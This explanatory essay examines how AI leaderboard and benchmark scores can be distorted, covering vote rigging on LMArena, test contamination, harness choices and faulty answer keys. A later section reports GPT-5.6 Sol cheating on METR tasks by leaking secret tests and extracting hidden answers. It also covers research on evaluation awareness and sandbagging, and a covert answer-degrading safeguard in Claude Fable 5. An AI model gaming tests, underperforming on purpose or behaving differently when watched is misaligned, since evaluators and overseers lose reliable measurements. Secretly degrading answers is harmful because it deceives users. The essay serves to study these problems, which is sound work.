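An attacker wastes fewer comparisons by also voting in those without the favoured model, because these votes affect its rank too. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks with 20,000 false votes. The favoured model rose about four places when they manipulated only the comparisons in which it appeared, and about ten when they manipulated all of them. It rose five or six places even when it appeared in none of the manipulated comparisons. But the favoured models started at about 92nd place on average, and moving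 a model near the top is usually harder. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models:

- **False votes.** Adding up to 10,000 raised models by as many as 15 or 20 places, depending on how the researchers chose the votes.
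- **Chosen questions.** Someone can vote honestly but ask only about things the favourite does well. This raised models by up to 15 places. Questions in Hungarian, for example, moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th.
- **Extra models.** Adding ten copies of another model raised the favourite by up to 15 places, though one to seven was more typical.

A model can do unusually well against one particular opponent, and adding copies of that opponent gives those wins more weight. Extra copies would make no difference if a single rating fully described each model.

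Combining chosen questions with extra models raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. The attack also added 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the data. The researchers found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data, so the same attack would take about 500,000 votes on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million. LMArena's code and search leaderboards have roughly as many votes as the researchers' data, so they are much more vulnerable.

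None of these researchers tried to change the live ranking. Min and colleagues used the live site only to collect answers from three models, and identified the model in 22 to 30 out of 30 cases in each test. That is good evidence that the models are recognisable, but nobody has shown that thousands of false votes would get past the site's defences. LMArena told Huang and colleagues in early 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, which does not rule out undetected ones.

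### Defences against false votes

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on a site with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training a program to recognise the attacker's chosen model. Requiring voters to log in makes each account more expensive, and limiting votes per account forces an attacker to use more accounts. With a limit of 100 comparisons per account, for instance, 45,000 comparisons would take 450 accounts. LMArena already had limits and bot protection, and was adding logins and tests to tell humans from machines.

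The site could also ignore repeated questions. An attacker would then pay about $2.20 per comparison, or $99,000 for 45,000 of them, unless they could recognise the chosen model from any answer. That seems a strong deterrent to someone betting on a small contract, but a large AI company could easily afford it. Logins may also discourage honest people who prefer to vote anonymously.

Anomaly detection looks for accounts that vote strangely. In one simulation, Min and colleagues suspended accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row, which eliminated 80% of the gain from a crude attack. Attackers who imitated ordinary voters were much harder to catch. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for models that were very unlikely to win, but the more sophisticated attacks still raised a model by over six places. This filter also discards honest votes when a weak model gives a surprisingly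 good answer.

Huang and colleagues suggest showing users slightly inaccurate ratings, so that attackers who copy the public ranking in their votes reveal themselves. Larger errors catch more attackers but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

### Limits, full publication and other ways to count votes

None of these defences prevents a company from choosing its luckiest version. In the example above, limiting a company to three versions instead of ten would reduce the expected excess from 23 points to 13. Limits would also make it harder to help a favourite by adding many similar models. But they would restrict honest testing, and a company might submit more versions through a partner.

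Publishing every score would let readers see how many versions a company had tried and estimate how much of the best score was luck. LMArena says it publishes scores only for available models so that people can check the results. That is a reasonable argument for leaving unreleased models out of the ranking, but not for hiding how many versions a company tested. If every score were published, though, companies might do more of their testing elsewhere, where outsiders would see even less.

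LMArena could remove the luck by ignoring votes from before a model's release. It has discarded older votes at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the change but gives no reason for it. New votes would still favour a version designed to please LMArena's users.

Counting votes differently can limit some attacks. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by models that perform well. The largest gain from adding extra models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They also propose giving equal weight to different groups of questions, so that a large number of Hungarian questions would count for less. Someone would have to choose the groups, and a language that few people use could count as much as English.

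LMArena already corrects for some biases. When it began including votes from a new type of comparison in May 2026, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using, and it adjusted the ratings for both biases. Publishing a range of possible ranks for each model would also discourage people from reading much into a difference of a few points. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) lists several recent proposals of this kind.

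### Who pays for the leaderboard

LMArena sells private evaluations to companies it ranks, according to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an investment research page that puts the number of tests before release at more than 300. Sacra points out that even the appearance of bias could damage the business, because it depends on people believing that nobody can buy a rank. LMArena therefore has a reason to be fair, but also a reason to keep private testing attractive to the developers who pay for it.

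There is no public evidence that a payment has ever changed a rating. LMArena has published its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work, but not how many versions of a model a customer tried before one appeared on the leaderboard.

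## Benchmark scores and who controls the test

Someone has to write a benchmark's tasks, keep the answers secret, run the test, mark it and publish the result. A person at any of these steps can change a model's score without changing the model. False votes cannot raise the score as they could on LMArena, because benchmarks don't use votes.

### From the first question to the published score

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. Whoever sets it up has as much influence over the score as the people who write the questions.

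| Step | Who controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Academics, nonprofits or AI companies | The tasks suit one company's models, or the official answers are wrong |
| Keeping them secret | The owner, and anyone the owner shares them with | A developer trains a model on them |
| Setting up the harness | The tester or the developer | One model gets better tools, memory or instructions than another |
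| Grading | The author of the answer key, a program or another AI model | Right answers lose marks, or wrong ones gain them |
| Publishing | Usually the developer | The developer shows only its best result |

One company can control several of these steps. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the flagship model it released in September 2026, compares Astra with rival models on dozens of tests. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health questions, OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to mark the answers. On the coding test FrontierCode, it gave Astra extra instructions to write clean code and avoid needless files, and the footnote mentions no such instructions for the other models. When OpenAI tested a model at several effort settings, it published the highest score.

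OpenAI disclosed all of this in footnotes, and its tables include tests that Astra lost. But few people who see a headline score will read the footnotes. Some models also cheat on tests, which can distort the results.

### How far chance can move a score

Even an honest score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores 80%, this gives:

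| Questions | Standard error | Likely range of the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 76% to 84% |

If two models score around 80% on different 50-question tests, the gap between their scores has to reach about 16 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A smaller gap can be enough if both models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard question then tends to lower both scores.

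A model can also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. The research institute Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems each time, scoring 13%, but it solved only four of the same problems in both runs. The two runs used different software, so luck may not explain the whole difference.

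A small standard error is no protection if the model has already seen the answers.

### Detecting contamination

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Developers collect huge amounts of text and code from the internet, where many benchmarks are also published. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a real bug and has to change the code to fix it. The correct fix, written by a human programmer, is public.

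Researchers can detect contamination by asking a model to recite the test. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the fix or details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

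Recitation proves that a model has seen a task, but it doesn't show how much this raised the model's score. OpenAI had better evidence of the effect on scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible because their tests required details missing from the task descriptions. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software's developers had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, though the model may have solved some of them by guessing well.

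A tester can also use a held-out set, which is a set of questions kept from developers so that they cannot train models on them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain type of question and has memorised the answers to 30% of a 500-question public test. It will score about 72% on that test (all of the memorised 30%, plus 60% of the rest) and about 60% on held-out questions. With only 50 held-out questions, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so a 12-point gap could easily be luck. With 500, the standard error is about 3 points, and luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

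The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Easier held-out questions can hide contamination, and harder ones can create the appearance of it. Testers can check for a difference in difficulty with models from developers who never had access to either set. If those models show the same gap, difficulty is probably the cause.

ExploitBench measures whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that its models might have read about these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version from ones discovered between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Prior exposure to the older vulnerabilities may explain some of the drop, but the newer ones may also be harder to exploit. Astra scored well above Sol on both versions, so the ranking of the two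 models seems more reliable than either model's score.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret once testing starts. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. The developer could keep them and train its next model on them, although that would probably break its own rules on customer data.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

People can doubt a benchmark's scores even when its questions are secret, as happened with FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original, very difficult problems for it. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it.

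The following month, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rivals solved around 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding only then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch still did not say that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. A contractor on the project wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most contributors seemed to believe the questions and answers would stay fully private.

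Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, though, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

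Epoch was still finalising a held-out set of 50 problems at that point, so it could not yet use the set to check the December score. In April 2025, it tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that both the model and the test had changed since December, so the drop is weak evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest group. The figures for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

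| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's results gave no evidence of contamination, and that neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. Those conclusions are fair, but the held-out sets are too small to rule much out. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 25 points. In Tier 4, both models scored about twice as high or higher on problems OpenAI had never seen, probably because those problems are easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a small benefit from having seen the other problems. The scores of rivals' models on the same two groups would help settle this.

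These results also came from a faulty test, even though expert mathematicians had vetted the original problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. It had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

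Errors like these lower the best models' scores the most, because a weak model would have failed most of the faulty problems anyway. If 40% of official answers are wrong, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 54% and one that can solve 30% scores 18%, so a real gap of 60 points shrinks to 36.

The correction also makes progress hard to measure. By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4, all models together had solved only 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%. Better models certainly account for some of the increase, but no one can tell how much without running an old model on the corrected test.

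### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark. It had three software engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that seemed fair. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains.

The review covered only the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions for minor differences, such as not using a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single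 bug in a mathematics program, while the tests covered three. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

The auditors found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks they examined, or 59.4%. That is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the true share may be higher because they did not examine the other 362. Looking only at o3's failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it will miss most tests that are too lenient, because a model passes those.

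If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. The leading models were already close to that, which supports OpenAI's explanation for the slowdown.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. The two counts are 27% and 34% of the public tasks, which OpenAI summarised as about 30%.

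The filter could have missed broken tasks among the other 445, but the engineers may have been readier to find faults because they knew the tasks they were reviewing had been flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the whole benchmark, reports that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if lenient tests let incomplete solutions pass. Without those tasks, its two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, which is closer to the outsider's estimate.

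If about a quarter of the tasks are unsolvable, no model should score much above 75%, yet the best score had reached 80.3%. Some models may have guessed the required names from the surrounding code or remembered the original fix. OpenAI found some contamination, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. The auditors may also have classified some difficult tasks as broken.

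OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result of its audit, because it sells models that compete on these benchmarks. A company benefits when people stop trusting a test on which its models trail competitors' models. OpenAI also looked for faults only in tasks that o3 had failed. If it had deleted the 82 faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified and published new scores, o3 would have gained more than a rival that happened to fail different tasks.

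In OpenAI's favour, it stopped using the benchmark instead of rescoring it, published evidence of contamination in its own model, and retracted its own advice. Anyone can inspect the public tasks, and the outside audit broadly agrees. I'm convinced that both tests are badly flawed, but would put less weight on the exact percentages. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from one of its indices in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

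Outsiders can find faults in public benchmark tasks, but models also train on them. Keeping tasks private lowers that risk, but FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected for 19 months while few people could see its problems. As a compromise, Epoch publishes 12 problems and keeps the rest private, which lets readers judge the style of the questions but not find every error.

### One model with two scores on the same day

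ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer moves. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses and published both results on the day the model launched. Astra scored 62.7% on one and 99.9% on the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

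The main difference was memory. On the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it also preserved the private reasoning behind earlier moves and replaced long histories with summaries, a method called compaction. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that without its earlier reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

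The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At the same setting, the harness changed the score by 36 to 80 points. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

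Both ways of testing are reasonable. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI system should be able to solve the games that way. The other harness is closer to what OpenAI's customers can use. Its result also seems fairer to compare with people's scores, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. But the 99.9% score can't show that Astra is better than a rival that nobody has tested with its own developer's memory features.

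OpenAI makes this comparison on its launch page. A table there lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 come from the Standard harness, but OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness and two changed settings. The table therefore suggests a gain of 92 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, when the gain with both models on the Standard harness was 55 points.

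A harness can reverse a ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, which put it ahead of Opus 5. OpenAI called the improvement a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. ARC Prize accepted such results "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

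Lack of time also limits a tester's choices. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the organisation tested that model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort setting because the testing window was short. Astra had six chances to produce a best score, which was a real advantage on the Standard harness, where its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies and tests some of their models. It says the money does not influence testing or scores. It also publishes its testing software and the models' answers on public tasks, so outsiders can check part of that claim.

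### Combining tests into an index

A composite index combines several benchmark scores into one number. This can reduce the effect of luck or of one bad test, but someone has to choose the tests and decide how much each counts.

The choice of weights can decide which model comes first. OpenAI's launch page gives these scores for Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge:

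| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Index with equal weights | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| Index with Humanity's Last Exam counted twice | 70.7 | 72.6 |

Astra leads if every benchmark counts equally, and Fable 5.1 leads if Humanity's Last Exam counts twice. Neither weighting is obviously wrong. A mathematician might prefer the first and a general researcher the second.

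Even when an index weights its tests equally, tests with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. If most models score between 93% and 96% on one test and between 8% and 99% on another, the second will largely decide the order. The choice of harness also affects an index. In an index of ten equally weighted tests that included ARC-AGI-3, using Astra's score of 99.9% instead of its 62.7% would add 3.7 points to its total. By comparison, OpenAI's page puts Astra only 0.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted composite.

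Indices also change. When Artificial Analysis removes a faulty benchmark, as it did with SWE-bench Pro, a model's index score can rise or fall even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI labels the figures on its page as version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, and readers shouldn't compare them with figures from another version. Adding more tests also doesn't fix a fault that the tests share. If five coding benchmarks all take their tasks from public software projects, tasks from all five may be in models' training data.

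### What a score needs to state

A reader can judge a benchmark score only if the publisher states:

- **The model.** Its exact version and effort setting, and whether the public can use that version.
- **The harness.** The tools, memory, instructions and limits on the model, the cost, and whether competing models had the same conditions.
- **The test.** Its version, the number of questions, the standard error, and any known faults.
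- **Access.** Who wrote and paid for the questions, who has seen the questions and answers, and the score on held-out questions.
- **Grading.** Who or what marked the answers, and whether people checked passes as well as failures.
- **Other attempts.** How many versions, settings and runs the tester tried before choosing this result.
- **Corrections.** What has changed since publication. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of Astra's published figures after launch.

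Grading needs particular attention because companies have a reason to look for errors that lower their scores but not for errors that raise them. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, it found faults in two problems and gave several OpenAI models credit they had missed. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers thought lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, a problem that developers would be unlikely to report.

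Epoch's current FrontierMath page comes close to this standard. It gives the full prompt, the tools and limits, a record of changes and a statement about OpenAI's funding and access. Readers still have to trust that Epoch ran the model it names and marked the private problems correctly, although cryptographic checks might one day reduce the need for that trust.

Most of this information fits into a sentence or two. For example, a report could give Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 score as "62.7% at max effort, the best of six settings, on the Standard harness with only the model's own notes as memory, at a cost of $26,098."

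## Models that behave differently under test

Even a test with sound questions and an honest publisher can give a misleading score because of how the tested system behaves. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring to earn marks for work it hasn't done, which makes it look more capable than it is. It may recognise the test and act differently from how it would with real users, which can raise or lower its score. Or its developer may have added safeguards that, unknown to the evaluator, weaken or block some answers, so the model looks less capable than it is.

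METR (2026) ran into the scoring problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the length, which can be written as

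chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of 2.5-hour tasks, 67% of 5-hour tasks and 33% of 20-hour tasks.

On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 10-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing every 10-hour task. Nor does it mean that the model can work alone for 10 hours.

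METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which requires some tasks that the model usually fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results set no firm upper limit on its ability. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

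### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness, though it thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect the rate.

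| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how much the estimate depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a suite has tasks of only two lengths, and a model honestly solves 80% of the two-hour tasks. In 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, it solves 30 honestly, fails 30 and cheats in 40. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate on the long tasks is 30%, and the curve through the two points crosses 50% at about 7 hours, which is the model's time horizon. Excluding the cheating runs leaves 30 successes out of 60, so the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, only 10 points lower than on the two-hour tasks, and the horizon is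 about 420 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 16 hours, so that last figure comes almost entirely from extending a nearly flat curve.

Discarding runs in which a model cheated may remove evidence of failure, because models may be more likely to cheat on tasks they cannot solve honestly. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

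METR's usual rule seems the best of the three for measuring what the model can do without cheating. Its estimate could still be too low, because some of the cheating runs might have succeeded if the model had not taken a shortcut, or too high, because any cheating that METR missed counted as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far ahead of both.

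METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An outside evaluator therefore had to rely partly on the developer's numbers to answer an important safety question.

### Too few long tasks

The suite has too few long tasks, and better detection of cheating would not fix that. In January 2026, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. Where it lacks reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who checked the task for faults.

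*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis for which AI wrote nearly all the code, tested how much errors in the human task times affect the results. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that lengthens all the task times by the same factor also raises every model's horizon by the same factor. The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon of any one model, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs that model's horizon.

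The curve's shape is also an approximation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

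In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks should make it easier to put an upper limit on a strong model's capabilities, but METR had to estimate how long people would take.

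### Evidence that models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent measurement of it in *EvalDetectBench*, a project with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked each model up to five questions, such as whether the user had a real need or was measuring performance.

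The researchers scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

Small differences between models' scores mean little, because the scores depend on who wrote the conversations the models read. All the judges rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements, enough to change the order of the models. An unsuitable set of questions could also lower a model's score by up to 0.08.

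Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so they measured how well models can recognise a test when prompted. They treat this as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, which holds only if the models answer honestly.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the internal activity of six models, could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but this doesn't prove that the models use it.

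Models also sometimes mention a test in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. More recently, TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as writing that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Counting written remarks misses cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it.

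### Whether recognition changes the result

Even imperfect recognition of tests could hide a lot of bad behaviour. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests and misclassifies 20% of real conversations as tests, which is roughly the accuracy that an AUROC of 0.88 implies. If it misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests, it will misbehave in 2% of tests and 8% of real conversations.

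It is harder to establish whether models behave this way. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only whether a model believes it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of these. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity and also saw changes in safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the changes varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with public weights.

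These findings can all be correct, since the experiments used different models and measured different behaviour. A model might answer a factual question the same way whether or not it suspects a test, yet be more careful about breaking a rule when it does suspect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to check whether a model behaves differently under test, but it is poor evidence that the model does.

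Models that mention a test tend to behave more safely, but this correlation is weaker evidence than the experiments. A cautious model may both comment on odd requests and refuse them, without one causing the other. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may do something harmful in a simulation because it can tell there will be no consequences.

In a case that Anthropic reported in 2026, an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. That was honest, but if evaluators always did this, the models most likely to recognize tests would get the fewest outside assessments.

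### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also hide what it can do by giving wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score can lead to looser restrictions. Li and colleagues cite work by van der Weij and colleagues (2025) showing that language models can underperform strategically. The researchers told or trained the models to do this, so the results don't show how often a model would choose to sandbag.

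Clumsy sandbagging is easy to catch. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so a model that scores 10% on 500 questions is avoiding the right answers. But a model that could score 80% and deliberately scores 60% looks just like a weaker model. Evaluators might compare the score with the model's results on similar work, or check whether its reasoning reaches the right answer before it gives a wrong one.

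Sandbagging could also distort measurements of evaluation awareness. A model could hide its awareness by labeling tests as real conversations, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for this.

### The hidden filter in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's 319-page system card (the company's safety document for it) described an unusual safeguard that would make answers to requests about developing advanced language models less useful without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, whose examples of such work include designing AI chips and building training systems. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) contrasts this safeguard with the model's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which visibly passed the user to a less powerful model.

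Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said the restriction avoided speeding up "the actors most willing to violate" its terms, which already banned using Claude to build competing models. Critics included people who usually side with the company on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was obstructing elsewhere.

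Within about a day, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Willison welcomed the change but wrote that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

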